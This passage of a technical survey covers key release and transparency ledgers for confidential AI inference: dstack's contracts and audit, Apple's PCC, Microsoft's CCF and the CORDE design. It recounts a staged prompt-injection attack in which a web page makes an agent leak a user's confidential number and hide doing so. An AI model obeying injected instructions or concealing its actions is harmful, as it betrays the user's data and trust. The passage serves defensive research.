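| System and user configuration files | No | The host |

dstack delivers secrets to an application as environment variables, which are named settings that a program reads when it starts. The owner encrypts the values with the application's public key, so the host can't read them. But the host can get the same public key, encrypt its own values and substitute them. zkSecurity rated this a medium-severity problem because the effect depends on what the application does with the values.

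For the committee's model, the developer would pass the key to the weights, $k$, as an encrypted environment variable. A malicious host could encrypt a different model under its own key and swap in both. The original weights would stay secret, but the approved server would answer users with the wrong model without their knowing. The server could prevent this by checking the weights against a hash in the manifest.

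DstackApp identifies each machine on its list by a device ID, which dstack derives from an identifier of the TDX platform. Before Phala Cloud moves an application to a new machine, the owner has to add that machine's ID to the list. Owners can instead allow any device, which is simpler but gives up a partial defence against relay attacks.

### From quote to key

An Intel TDX virtual machine keeps its measurements in registers. One register holds the hash of the firmware and can't change after launch. Four others, RTMR0 to RTMR3, accept additions:

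$$R_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{SHA384}(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, d)$$

where $d$ is the hash of the new item. Software can add to a register but can't set it to a value of its choice, so a program that starts late can't erase the record of what started before it. dstack uses RTMR3 for the application and the other registers for the operating system underneath.

zkSecurity traced the start-up sequence inside the virtual machine, and Phala's *KMS and Key Delivery* outlines the exchange with the key service. Together they give these steps:

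1. The host starts a dstack image and passes the manifest to it in a shared folder. The hardware measures the firmware, and each layer measures the next.
2. The operating system hashes the manifest and adds the application's identity, the compose hash and an identifier for this particular instance to RTMR3.
3. The virtual machine generates a key pair and obtains a quote over its registers and the public key. It opens an encrypted connection to the key service, and each side checks the other's attestation.
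4. The key service verifies the quote against Intel's root certificates. A log of the additions to RTMR3 allows it to recompute the register and confirm which compose hash went in.
5. The key service looks up the relevant hashes and the device ID in the contracts.
6. If every check passes, it derives the application's keys and sends them over the connection.
7. The operating system opens the application's encrypted disk, decrypts the environment variables, runs any pre-launch script and starts the containers.

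Phala's outline of step 5 includes only the two lists in DstackApp. Lit Protocol describes four lookups, two in each contract. Its version amounts to

$$\text{release} \iff \mathrm{Verify}(Q) \;\wedge\; o_Q \in O \;\wedge\; s \in S \;\wedge\; c_Q \in C_a \;\wedge\; d_Q \in D_a$$

The key service establishes the operating system image $o_Q$, compose hash $c_Q$ and device ID $d_Q$ from the quote $Q$ and its accompanying data. The key service's own measurement is $s$. DstackKms holds the lists $O$ and $S$. The DstackApp of application $a$ holds $C_a$ and $D_a$.

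The check on the operating system matters as much as the check on the compose hash, because the operating system writes the compose hash into RTMR3. A modified operating system could record an approved hash and run different software. The check on $s$ is useful mainly when an existing node of the key service performs it on a new node before sharing secrets with it, since a tampered service could skip a check on itself.

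None of these lookups covers the GPU, so a model server on dstack has to verify its GPU with code inside the approved containers, as the committee's server did.

### One root key for every application

dstack's key service doesn't store a separate key for each application. It derives all of them from root secrets that it generates once. Zhou and colleagues use a standard key derivation function for this, and two of the keys can be written as

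$$k_{\text{disk}} = F(K_0, \text{“disk”}, a, i), \qquad k_{\text{env}} = F(K_0, \text{“env”}, a)$$

where $K_0$ is the root key, $a$ the application's identity and $i$ the instance's. The labels stand for whatever keeps keys with different purposes apart. An application also gets a key for signing and one for issuing certificates.

The compose hash isn't among the inputs. zkSecurity found that $a$ defaults to the first 20 bytes of the original manifest's hash and stays the same after later updates, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as a hash of the application's code and configuration, which suggests that an update would change it. In Lit Protocol's deployment, $a$ is the address of its DstackApp contract. An updated application therefore receives the same keys as before and can open its old disk, even on a different machine. Hardware sealing in its strictest form would block access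 after either an update or a move to another machine. But anyone who gets a malicious version's hash onto the list gains access to the application's existing data as well as its new data.

Anyone who learns $K_0$ can derive every application's keys without going through the contracts. Zhou and colleagues describe two ways to hold it. In simple duplication, the first node of the key service generates $K_0$ and gives a full copy to each later node once it has verified that node's attestation. The service can recover as long as one node survives, but a break-in at any node exposes $K_0$.

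The alternative is threshold sharing, which splits the root so that no node has all of it. For a threshold of three, the shares come from a polynomial

$$f(x) = K_0 + r_1 x + r_2 x^2$$

with random coefficients $r_1$ and $r_2$, calculated modulo a large prime. Node $j$ stores only $f(j)$. Any three points determine the curve and therefore $K_0$, but for any two points there is a curve through every possible value of $K_0$, so two nodes together learn nothing about it. The nodes use multi-party computation, a way of calculating jointly on private inputs, to derive application keys from their shares.

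Zhou and colleagues write that they have developed both versions. Phala's set-up instructions match duplication, the single-machine version, because a command called Onboard.Bootstrap generates the root keys inside one confidential virtual machine. *KMS and Key Delivery* refers readers to a design document for multi-party key generation, but its set-up procedure has no step for distributing shares. There is good evidence that people can deploy the single-machine version, but the threshold version is better treated as a design until Phala shows it in service.

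When the root is duplicated, the security of key management depends on the TEE, because every node keeps $K_0$ in memory that only the TEE protects. This contradicts one of Zhou and colleagues' main claims, that the key service relies on TEEs only to measure its program and not for the fundamental security of key management. Threshold sharing would help against the compromise of one machine, but less against a flaw in Intel TDX if all the nodes ran on TDX.

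### An update to the committee's server

Suppose the committee of five adopts dstack. It sets up a Safe, a multisignature wallet, and keeps its threshold, so the wallet carries out a transaction only when at least three members have signed. The committee also places a timelock between the Safe and DstackApp. A timelock is a contract that holds an approved action for a set period, which the committee chooses to be 48 hours, before anyone can execute it. The current server has compose hash $c_1$.

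1. Engineers fix a bug and build a new container image. The image has a new digest, which they put in the compose file, and the manifest's hash becomes $c_2$.
2. The data-centre operator is impatient and starts the new version at once. The virtual machine boots and produces a genuine quote, but DstackApp doesn't list $c_2$, so the key service refuses to release any keys. The approval of $c_1$ is no help to the new version.
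3. Committee members rebuild the image from source, read the manifest and compute $c_2$ themselves.
4. At noon on Monday, the third member signs. The Safe then schedules the addition of $c_2$ in the timelock.
5. From noon on Wednesday, anyone can execute the scheduled action. DstackApp now lists $c_2$.
6. The operator restarts the server. The key service finds $c_2$ on the list and derives the same application keys as before. The server uses them to decrypt $k$, and with $k$ it decrypts the weights.

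Zhou and colleagues describe a seven-step version in which the shared contract copies the approval into its own records before the key service acts on it. In Phala's current, simpler description, the key service reads DstackApp directly.

Phala's *On-chain Governance Model* recommends five to seven signers from at least two organisations, a threshold of at least two-thirds, and a delay of 24 to 72 hours. A committee of five would therefore need four signatures, since three is slightly below two-thirds. Neither the Safe nor the timelock is part of dstack. Without them, the owner's wallet alone can approve new software, and the approval takes effect immediately.

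The delay gives outsiders time to notice a bad approval, but they may have no power to block it. If three committee members colluded to approve a server that copies out the weights, a developer who saw the pending action on Monday would have until Wednesday to get the machines switched off, have the encrypted weights deleted, or persuade the Safe's signers to cancel the action. This only helps if someone is watching the contract and the people who control the machines and storage cooperate.

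### What removing a hash leaves in place

The timelock also slows revocation. If the committee finds a dangerous flaw in $c_2$ and signs its removal at noon on a Monday, servers running $c_2$ can keep obtaining keys until noon on Wednesday. Phala makes no exception for emergencies and advises owners to plan for the wait. The earlier 50-block limit could add about 10 minutes on Ethereum, which hardly matters compared with 48 hours.

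The owner of a DstackApp can be any contract, so a committee could avoid the long wait by writing an owner contract that delays additions but carries out removals at once. Someone who stole enough signing keys could then shut the service down immediately but would still have to wait to approve malicious software. For a valuable model, that looks like a better tradeoff than Phala's standard timelock.

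Once the removal takes effect, the key service stops releasing keys to $c_2$. Servers already running $c_2$ can continue until they restart, because dstack saved their keys in a file inside the virtual machine and nothing in the start-up sequence makes a running server request them again.

Removal doesn't change the application's keys either. If $c_2$ leaked $k_{\text{env}}$, whoever has the leaked copy can also decrypt the next approved version's secrets, because that version uses the same key. The owner could get new keys by moving to a new DstackApp, which has a new identity. Zhou and colleagues also describe rotating the root key. The key service generates a new root, keeps both roots valid while applications re-encrypt their data, and then destroys the old one. They distinguish this from rotating the shares of a threshold-held root, which replaces the nodes' shares but leaves $K_0$ and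 all application keys unchanged.

Key rotation can protect data that the owner later encrypts with new keys, but it doesn't protect old ciphertext if an attacker has both a copy of it and the old key. For model weights, the old ciphertext is usually the valuable part because the developer may not change the weights for months.

### What the auditors found

Two consultants from zkSecurity reviewed dstack from 26 May to 13 June 2025. They examined the libraries for attested connections, the program that provides keys and quotes to containers, the start-up tool, and the recipes for building the operating system image. They reported one high-severity problem and seven of medium severity.

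The most serious problem was in the firmware dstack used, which comes in two configurations for TDX. dstack used the one that trusts the host's virtual machine manager, although a confidential virtual machine is supposed to keep the host out. Phala switched to the other configuration.

A medium-severity finding shows why the contract lookup is essential. A manifest can include a pre-launch script, which runs with full administrator rights before the containers start. The test set-up in dstack's own instructions started a key service that had no policy on updates and returned an application's original keys whatever the compose hash was. A malicious host could add a script to the manifest, restart the virtual machine and have the script send out the application's long-term secrets. Adding the script changed the compose hash, and the quote correctly included the new hash, but the key service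 did not check it.

The attack worked only against this default test service. A key service that checked DstackApp would have rejected the altered manifest. Phala responded by expanding the documentation, so the risk remains for anyone who uses the test configuration in production.

The auditors did not review the key service and recommended a separate audit of it. The contracts and Phala's library for verifying quotes, a Rust rewrite of Intel's reference code, were also outside the listed scope, but the auditors noticed two faults in the library. It checked only one of the bits that mark a virtual machine as open to debugging, which attackers couldn't yet exploit because Intel had reserved the other bits for future use. It also did not check Intel's lists of revoked certificates, which at the time already included certificates revoked because of compromised keys. The audit therefore offers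 some assurance about the operating system but much less about the code that decides whether to release a key.

Phala fixed both faults in the library. It also removed a tool that could have let the host run commands inside the virtual machine, and stopped the host from using file links to make the virtual machine copy its own memory. It addressed several other findings through documentation. For the environment variables, it wrote a security guide and planned a built-in authentication mechanism. It argued that dstack does not need to measure the remaining configuration files.

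### Who controls the contracts

The wallet that creates a DstackApp initially owns it and can transfer ownership to a Safe, a timelock or another contract. Phala says its own servers never write to a customer's DstackApp, and concludes that an attacker who took over those servers could get the key service to accept new code only if the customer's wallet approved it.

That claim is too strong, because the customer doesn't control DstackKms. The owner of DstackKms can approve a new operating system image, and a malicious image could record an approved compose hash while running different code. It would then receive the application's keys without any change to DstackApp, but only on a machine that the application allows. The owner could also approve a malicious build of the key service. Under duplication, an existing node would give the malicious node the root key, and the application's device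 list would be irrelevant.

Both approvals would be visible on the blockchain, but to see both, customers would have to watch the shared contract as well as their own. DstackKms is also upgradeable, according to Phala's *Deploy On-chain KMS Smart Contracts*. Callers use a proxy, a contract at a fixed address that holds the lists and forwards each call to code stored elsewhere. An upgrade points the proxy at different code, so anyone who has read the contract's source needs to read it again after every upgrade.

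Lit Protocol's deployment on Base shows how ownership can work in practice. A Safe whose signers come from Lit owns its DstackApp, and a separate Safe controlled by Phala owns DstackKms. Lit suggests three checks for outsiders:

- The running software's compose hash should be on DstackApp's list.
- DstackApp's owner should be the Safe, so that one signer can't change the list alone.
- The application identity that the service reports should match DstackApp's address. Otherwise an outsider might be inspecting a contract that has nothing to do with the service.

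These checks are easy to make, and the chain records every hash that the Safe has added or removed. For the first and third, an outsider also needs a verified quote, because a dishonest service could report an approved hash and the right address. Lit's claim that no single party can change the list is true of individual signers, but Lit itself can still change it if all the signers answer to Lit. The committee in the example avoids this problem only if its members are independent of the developer.

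A customer who doesn't want to depend on Phala's signers can deploy a DstackKms and run the key service separately. Phala's *Run a dstack-kms CVM on GCP* explains how to do this on Google's cloud. The customer is then responsible for the operating system list, the root key and every upgrade.

### How the key service reads the chain

The general release rule requires a proof $\pi$ of the ledger state and a limit $\Delta$ on its age. The lookups that Phala and Lit describe include neither, so the security of a key release depends heavily on where the key service gets its ledger data.

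Phala's guide for Google's cloud describes two ways for the key service to read the chain, selected with the USE_LIGHT_CLIENT setting. In the "direct RPC" option, the service queries an RPC provider and accepts the response. The other option runs the Helios light client. The guide is for customers who run their own key service, so it doesn't show which method Phala's hosted service uses.

Phala's *Threat Model and Security Guarantees* acknowledges that, with direct RPC, a malicious provider could cause the key service to accept unauthorised software. If the service relied on one provider, that provider could bypass the committee's signatures and the 48-hour delay by falsely reporting that $c_2$ was already on the list. The document recommends comparing answers from several independent providers, which works unless all of them are compromised or colluding.

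Helios removes the need to trust a provider's answer about Ethereum, as long as the customer secures the starting checkpoint. Its developers earlier described the software as experimental.

The key service's settings may be a weak point. The RPC provider's address, the addresses of both contracts and the choice of Helios are all environment variables. Phala says that customers' machines encrypt these variables before sending them, but zkSecurity found that in ordinary applications a host could replace encrypted variables without being able to read them. If the same were possible here, the host could direct the key service to the host's own contract. zkSecurity didn't examine the key service, so this flaw is possible but unconfirmed. Anyone deploying the key service should check that the quote's measurements include these values.

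The choice of blockchain affects what a light client can prove. Phala recommends Base to first-time users because transactions there cost a fraction of a cent, and Ethereum to those who want "maximum decentralization". Its example settings use a public RPC server on Base's test network, although Base warns that its public servers limit requests and aren't suitable for production.

Base is a layer-2 chain, so it processes transactions itself and posts data about them to Ethereum. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase runs Base's sequencer, the server that orders transactions. The sequencer can't forge the committee's signatures, but it can delay a transaction that removes a hash. Layer-2 chains generally let users force a transaction through Ethereum instead, which takes longer.

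Phala describes the policy as code that thousands of blockchain nodes agree on. This description fits Ethereum better than Base, because Ethereum's validators don't execute a DstackApp on Base, so their signatures don't directly show which hashes it lists. A key service could run a full Base node and recompute the list from the data posted to Ethereum, but this requires much more software and storage than a light client. It could instead wait for Ethereum to accept a claim about Base's state, which can take hours or days on chains like Base.

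The quick alternative is to accept recent blocks on the sequencer's signature. Releasing a key then depends on one company's server reporting the contract's contents correctly. Full nodes would reject a block that misstated those contents, but the key service might already have released the key.

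## Ledgers run by the AI provider: Apple, Microsoft and CORDE

An AI company can run the ledger itself instead of relying on a public blockchain. This removes the need for a light client, and entries can be final within a fraction of a second. But the company then maintains the record that outsiders would use to check on it.

Apple and Microsoft have each built a service of this kind. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a third design, CORDE, for AI agents that handle private data. All three protect what users send to a model, so their keys decrypt requests and conversations rather than model weights.

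### Apple: the user's device releases the key

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles requests that need a larger model than the user's iPhone, Mac or other Apple device can run. It launched in 2024 on servers built around Apple's own chips. Apple measures the servers' whole operating system rather than shielding one program from it the way Intel SGX does. It also leaves out remote shells and general-purpose logging so that its own staff can't get into the servers.

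PCC has no separate key service. As Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the original design post, explains, the user's device decides which servers can read a request:

1. The device asks for servers, and Apple's load balancer offers a few that are likely to be free.
2. Each server supplies an attestation with its measurement and public key, and a certificate that Apple issued after inspecting the hardware.
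3. The device checks the certificate and compares the measurement with a transparency log, in which Apple publishes the measurements of all the code that runs on PCC.
4. It encrypts the request and encrypts the request's key to the public keys of those servers whose measurements match a release in the log.
5. The request travels through a relay run by another company, which hides the device's network address from Apple but can't read the contents.

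The release rule's approved set is whatever Apple has logged, and no committee votes on a release. The log prevents Apple from secretly running a special build that records prompts, because users' devices won't send data to a build until Apple has publicly logged its measurement. Apple says nobody can remove a release from the log without detection.

Apple publishes the software itself within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant updates come out first. Devices could therefore send prompts to a harmful release for almost three months before anyone outside Apple could examine it. Entries also can't be removed from an append-only log, so a device needs another rule, such as an expiry date, to stop it from trusting an old release with a known flaw.

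The load balancer and the relay limit what an attacker could do with a single compromised server. The load balancer routes requests without information about who sent them, so the attacker can't steer a chosen person's requests to that server and would have to wait for them to arrive by chance.

### What outsiders can check

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let anyone with a suitable Mac list the logged releases, check that the log is consistent, download the binaries and run a release in a virtual machine. Apple has also published source code for some security-critical parts of the system.

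*A Standard for Claiming Transparency and Falsifiability* (Laurie, Santoro and colleagues, 2026), a draft by Google employees, offers a scale for this kind of evidence. At level 1 the binary is public, and at level 2 outsiders can also run it. Level 3 requires public source code, level 4 requires that outsiders can rebuild the binary from it, and level 5 requires a formal proof of the security properties. A system is rated at the level of its weakest component. PCC as a whole seems to be at level 2, with some components at level 3.

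The missing step to level 4 has practical consequences. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, took apart the software on a Mac and an iPhone and confirmed that both follow the published PCC protocol. They then altered the tokens that devices use to prove they may use the service, and watched how Apple's servers reacted:

- The servers accepted a long-lived token whose signature the researchers had overwritten with zeros, although Apple's published source code contains a check of that signature.
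- They accepted single-use tokens between two and five times.
- They accepted a combination of tokens from two different Macs, although Apple's documentation says that they check that the tokens belong together.

These faults concern who may use PCC, not who can read prompts, and an attacker would still need a valid single-use token. Someone who read the source would have concluded that the servers perform the signature check. Outsiders can't reproduce the builds, so they can settle such a question only by analysing machine code or experimenting on the live service.

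Dittmar and colleagues also found a value that links each single-use token to the device's long-lived token. The server that processes a request could use this value to tell which requests came from the same device. Apple gives only that server all the information needed to do this.

### PCC on Google's servers

Apple extended PCC to Google Cloud on 8 June 2026, MacRumors reported in *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026). The new servers combine Intel TDX, NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode and Google's Titan security chip. In Google's account of the project, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) say the two companies also built an open-source version of the software that runs beneath the virtual machines.

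Apple no longer owns the buildings or designs the processors, so its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists measures to compensate. One is a second append-only ledger covering every Google machine in the PCC fleet. Like dstack's list of device IDs, it is meant to ensure that a quote from a genuine Intel processor isn't enough if the processor is in some other building. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation must trace back to at least two manufacturers, so one stolen signing key should not be enough to forge it. A separate confidential virtual machine that takes no outside input holds the servers' private keys.

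Apple said in June that the Google servers would gain full protections gradually over a preview period lasting through the summer, and promised an updated security guide later in the year. *Change record* (2026), from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, shows that Apple reorganised and expanded the guide on 7 July. No topic listed on the contents page that ConductAtlas captured mentions Google Cloud.

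Two of those topics show where PCC is heading. The first is "transitive trust", in which a PCC server checks other servers' attestations on behalf of the user's device. The device checks that one server and relies on its software to check the rest. The second is an agent that uses tools over several turns and keeps limited state between requests, whereas the 2024 design assumed that a server keeps nothing from a request after answering it.

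### Split views and witnesses

An operator who can't delete a log entry may still be able to hide it with a split view. To run a rogue release, someone could show phones a log that contains the release's measurement and show researchers a log that omits it. Ryan's decryption device guards against this attack by signing its own root.

Detecting this split view requires some contact between the two audiences, who can compare the signed root hashes of their trees. In PCC, users' devices keep transparency data about the servers they have used. Users could compare these data with the public log, but few will.

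Witnesses make the comparison routine. A witness is an independent party that stores the last top hash it saw from a log. When the log grows, the operator sends the witness the new top hash with a proof that the new tree extends the old one. If the proof holds, the witness adds its signature to the new top hash. A phone accepts a log only if enough witnesses have signed its top hash.

If there are $N$ witnesses and phones require $q$ signatures, two conflicting versions of the log can both gain acceptance only if at least

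$$2q - N$$

witnesses sign both. With five witnesses and a threshold of three, one dishonest witness could be enough. A threshold of four requires three dishonest witnesses, but then phones can't use the service when two witnesses are offline. The four transparency commitments in Apple's 2024 post do not include witnesses.

The other approach is to run the log's own software in an enclave, so that the operator can't make it sign two conflicting histories. Microsoft has taken this approach furthest.

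### Microsoft: a recorded policy for releasing keys

Microsoft announced Azure AI confidential inferencing as a preview in September 2024. Its published design differs from Apple's in who releases the key. A PCC device encrypts to particular servers, whereas Microsoft's client encrypts to a public key that belongs to the service as a whole:

1. A key service, itself running in an enclave, generates a key pair and replaces it periodically.
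2. The client fetches the public key and encrypts its prompt to it. The key service supplies evidence of where the key came from and which release policy applies, which the client can check first.
3. A model server in a confidential virtual machine with a GPU sends its attestation evidence to the key service.
4. If the evidence satisfies the policy, the key service gives the server the private key, and the server decrypts the prompt.
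5. Microsoft's administrators can change the policy, but each change goes into a ledger that outside auditors can read.

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, describes the policy as publicly verifiable and says it specifies the approved versions of the model, the runtime software and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user's own).

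This arrangement is convenient because the client doesn't need to know which server will answer. But every approved server holds a private key that opens any request encrypted to the current public key, so one compromised server could open all of those requests. A compromised PCC server can open only the requests that devices encrypted to it. Replacing the keys often limits the damage.

The ledger in this design only records decisions. If an administrator approved a server build that copied prompts, the key service would release keys to it immediately, and auditors would find the change in the ledger afterwards. By contrast, dstack's contract can enforce a waiting period between approval and use.

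The service's status in 2026 is unclear. Bicakci mentions it as an existing service, as do Shiina and colleagues, but none of them tested it, so their papers are thin evidence of how widely customers use it or whether Microsoft has changed the design.

### A ledger replicated across enclaves

The Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) is Microsoft's open-source software for building ledgers inside enclaves. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works and reports that Microsoft already used it in production for Azure Confidential Ledger.

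A CCF service runs on several nodes, each with its own enclave. One node, the primary, executes users' requests, appends each resulting transaction to the ledger and copies the ledger to the other nodes. At intervals it signs the root of a Merkle tree over the whole ledger and appends the signature as a separate transaction. Once a majority of the nodes hold that signature transaction, it and everything before it are committed.

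With $n$ nodes, the service keeps working after

$$f = \left\lfloor \frac{n-1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

of them crash. Three nodes can lose one, and five can lose two.

By default, CCF answers a request as soon as the primary has executed it, before the transaction is committed. The answer includes a transaction ID, which the user can use later to check whether the transaction was committed. This is fine for many applications but dangerous for key release. If a program released a key as soon as it got the answer, and the primary then crashed, the log entry that justified the release could be lost.

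Anyone entitled to a receipt for a committed transaction can get one. The receipt consists of a signature over a Merkle root and the hashes that link the transaction to that root, so a third party can verify it without contacting the service. A receipt could serve as the proof $\pi$ in the release rule, but it stays valid after a revocation, so a key service that accepts receipts must separately check that they are recent.

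### Who votes, and what happens after a crash

CCF separates the operators who run the machines from the consortium members who govern the service. A member signs a proposal, such as one to let nodes with a new measurement join, and the other members submit signed ballots. A program called the constitution determines whether the votes are sufficient. The committee of five from the earlier example could write its three-out-of-five rule into the constitution. CCF stores governance data unencrypted, so an auditor with a copy of the ledger can follow every decision without a decryption key.

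The votes are only as independent as the members, as with the signers of Lit Protocol's Safe. According to Howard and colleagues, individual members need not be trusted, provided the consortium has several independent parties and a suitable constitution.

If a majority of the nodes fail, the remaining nodes can't commit anything new. The operators can restart the service from a single copy of the ledger on disk, but the confidential part is encrypted with a secret that the nodes kept in enclave memory. Each member holds a recovery share, and the new enclaves can decrypt that part only after a set number of members submit their shares.

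The copy may be out of date. An operator could supply one from before an inconvenient vote, such as one that revoked a flawed build. CCF can't rule this out, but it makes the recovery visible by giving the recovered service a new identity key, so anyone who stored the old key will notice the change. A key service that relies on CCF should therefore stop releasing keys when the identity key changes, until someone has compared the recovered ledger with other copies and receipts.

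Adding nodes protects against crashes but not against broken enclaves, and Howard and colleagues assume that the enclaves remain secure. Every node holds the private key for the service's identity, as with dstack's duplicated root key, so someone who extracted it from one node could certify a false history that outsiders would accept.

### CORDE: declare it, then disclose it

PCC's original design and Microsoft's service suit a model that reads a prompt and replies to the user. An agent also has to search the web, book tickets and call other companies' software, and each of these actions can carry private data out of the enclave. The provider may also want information from inside the enclave to investigate failures or abuse.

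Shiina and colleagues at the company Acompany propose a rule they call "confine or declare". Anything derived from a user's data, including summaries and search queries, stays in the enclave by default. It may go to the provider or a third party only after a ledger has committed an entry with the exact contents, the recipient and the stated reason. The user can read these entries later. A reply that only the user can decrypt doesn't count as a disclosure.

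They demonstrated the idea with a staged attack. A user gives an agent a confidential reference number, tells it not to send the number anywhere, and later asks for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contains instructions to open a "verification" address that includes the reference number, and not to mention doing so. The agent obeys and replies with only the opening hours. CORDE doesn't stop the leak, but its ledger contains the full outgoing address, and the user finds the number there.

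The user then reports the incident without revealing the number. An investigating agent inside the enclave reads the saved conversation, traces the request to the web page and writes a report that omits the number. That report is also a disclosure, so CORDE declares it before the provider can read it.

### How two honest logs can hide a disclosure

CORDE runs the model and the ledger in separate enclaves. Attestation shows the user that each runs the audited software, but that isn't enough.

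Suppose a provider starts two copies of the ledger software, A and B. Both have the right measurement and accurately record whatever they receive. The model's enclave sends its declarations to A. On Tuesday, an agent sends out three search queries that mention a user's illness, and A commits three declarations. On Wednesday, the user asks for their records, and the provider routes the request to B. B has no entries for this user, so it signs a statement that there are none. The user sees no sign of the three queries, even though the attestation is genuine, the log is intact and the signature is fresh.

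CORDE prevents this by giving each log its own key pair, which the ledger enclave generates when it starts. The public key, $pk_L$, identifies the log. Before sending any data, the user checks which $pk_L$ the model's enclave is using, and later accepts only records whose signatures trace back to that key. B doesn't have A's private key, so the user would reject B's answer.

The provider could also exploit saved conversations, if the service keeps them. While the user is offline, it could start a second model enclave that runs the approved software but is connected to B, and have it open the user's saved conversation. The user's checks on the original enclave would not cover this one. The provider could then request a summary of the conversation for a supposed safety review, and the enclave would declare the summary to B, where the user will never look.

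CORDE blocks this by having the ledger hold the conversation key $K_C$, which encrypts the saved conversations. If $M_I$ is the approved measurement of the model's enclave, the rule is

$$\text{release } K_C \iff \mathrm{Verify}(Q)\;\wedge\; m_Q = M_I\;\wedge\; \ell_Q = pk_L$$

where $Q$ is the quote of the enclave requesting the key, $m_Q$ its measurement and $\ell_Q$ the log to which it sends its declarations. The ledger returns $K_C$ over an encrypted channel to that enclave. Ledger A refuses the second enclave because $\ell_Q$ is B's key, and B can't help because it never had A's conversation key.

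Unlike the general release rule, this one needs no proof of the ledger's state and no limit on how old that state is, because the ledger holds its own state and releases the key itself. This works only while a single copy of the ledger is running and its memory is up to date. Shiina and colleagues assume that the operator can't clone the running ledger or roll it back.

### The seven requirements

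The full design sets three requirements (I1 to I3) for the inference enclave, which runs the model, and four (L1 to L4) for the ledger. $M_L$ is the approved measurement of the ledger.

| Requirement | What it demands | What the provider could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| I1 | Each disclosure follows the ledger's confirmation of a declaration with the same user, contents and recipient | Send data out and never declare it |
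| I2 | The inference enclave uses one ledger, fixed by $M_L$ and $pk_L$, and reports both truthfully | Switch to another log after the user's check |
| I3 | $K_C$ never leaves the inference enclave, which uses it only to encrypt and decrypt conversations | Export the key and read conversations elsewhere |
| L1 | The ledger confirms a declaration only after committing it | Disclose data on the strength of an entry that a crash then erases |
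| L2 | A successful read returns, unaltered, every declaration committed for the user before the read began | Leave out embarrassing entries |
| L3 | The ledger creates its own key pair, keeps the private half inside, and signs every response with it or with a key it has certified | Answer from a different log under the same name |
| L4 | The ledger gives $K_C$ only to an inference enclave with measurement $M_I$ that is bound to the same $pk_L$ | Open saved conversations in an enclave that reports to a hidden log |

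To meet I1, CORDE wraps user data in a special type in the Rust programming language. The function that sends data out accepts only values that the ledger has confirmed, and it can send each one only once. A separate checker looks for code that could leak data by another path, such as a file or a global variable. It examined 41,622 low-level program statements, including those in outside libraries, in under eight minutes.

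For L2, the ledger numbers each user's declarations consecutively. When a user asks for their records, the ledger signs the latest number with a nonce the user has just chosen. If that number is 7 and the user receives entries 1 to 4, 6 and 7, the user knows entry 5 is missing.

The prototype's ledger is an application on CCF, whose default behaviour needed three changes. The application waits for a commit before confirming a declaration, and it signs the Merkle root after every update to keep that wait short. It also handles each user's read as a new transaction, because an ordinary CCF read can come from a node that lags behind.

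### What declarations cost

Shiina and colleagues ran CORDE on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The ledger ran on three nodes in AMD SEV-SNP virtual machines. Another SEV-SNP virtual machine, with one NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode, ran the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. The workload was AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents complete everyday tasks through simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. The comparison system ran the same agent and model in a confidential virtual machine, without declarations or a ledger.

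| Measure, over 723 tasks | Without declarations | CORDE |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 153.66 s | 154.34 s (+0.44%) |
| Tasks completed successfully | 96 (13.28%) | 96 (13.28%) |
| Outside calls per task | 18.54 | 18.54 |
| Time spent on declarations per task | none | 0.801 s |
| Time per declaration | none | 43.19 ms |

The low success rate matters little here, because the model's requests, tool calls and final answers were identical in both systems. But the 0.44% depends heavily on the model being slow. The agent took about eight seconds per outside call and spent almost all of that time computing. If a faster set-up finished each task in 15 seconds with the same number of calls, declarations would add about 5%.

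In a separate test, client programs sent 1 KiB declarations to the ledger. Throughput levelled off at about 880 declarations per second with 64 requests in progress. Raising that to 256 did not increase throughput, but 95th-percentile latency rose from 153 to 399 milliseconds. At AppWorld's average rate of 0.12 declarations per second for each task, one ledger could serve roughly 7,300 tasks at a time. A provider could add more ledgers without reintroducing the split-view problem, because each user needs a complete record only of their own data.

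Shiina and colleagues also checked the ledger for each of the 13,402 outside calls that the simulated services received, and found a matching declaration for every one. When they deliberately made commits fail, the corresponding calls never went out. They present these results as evidence about the implementation, not as a formal proof.

### Where CORDE's guarantee stops

The design assumes a provider that wants to read private data but won't do anything that users could notice. Such a provider might still have an agent declare text that is written in a hidden code or encrypted so that only the provider can read it. The ledger would record the text, but the user would learn nothing from it. Shiina and colleagues assume that providers avoid this because the records can be examined later.

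A provider could also destroy the evidence. If enough ledger nodes crash, CORDE starts a new ledger with a new key pair instead of using CCF's recovery procedure, and the old declarations can no longer pass the user's checks. Users would get an error, but they might not be able to tell a cover-up from an ordinary failure. The same crash can make saved conversations unreadable, which gives the provider a reason to keep the ledger running.

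Shiina and colleagues did not analyse the server program that runs the model, and they trust it to keep users' data separate and to send nothing out on its own. They also exclude timing and other side channels, and what recipients do with the data they receive.

Users need trustworthy values for $M_I$, $M_L$ and $pk_L$ before they start, but CORDE leaves publishing them to other systems. Shiina and colleagues suggest a separate transparency log like Apple's. The user's software should also store $pk_L$ from the first session. If it fetched the key from the provider's website before each reading of the records, the provider could supply ledger B's key instead.

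### Prevention or later detection

Each of these systems blocks some actions outright and only exposes others, to different people:

| System | What it blocks in advance | What comes to light only later | Who can discover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's PCC | Sending requests to servers with unlogged software | Harmful software that Apple logged | Researchers who analyse the binaries, which can appear 90 days after logging |
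| Azure confidential inferencing | Releasing keys to servers outside the policy | A harmful change to the policy | Auditors who read the ledger |
| CCF with independent members | Changes without enough votes | A harmful change that enough members approved | Anyone with a copy of the ledger |
| CORDE | Disclosures without a declaration | Harmful disclosures that the agent or provider declared | The affected user |

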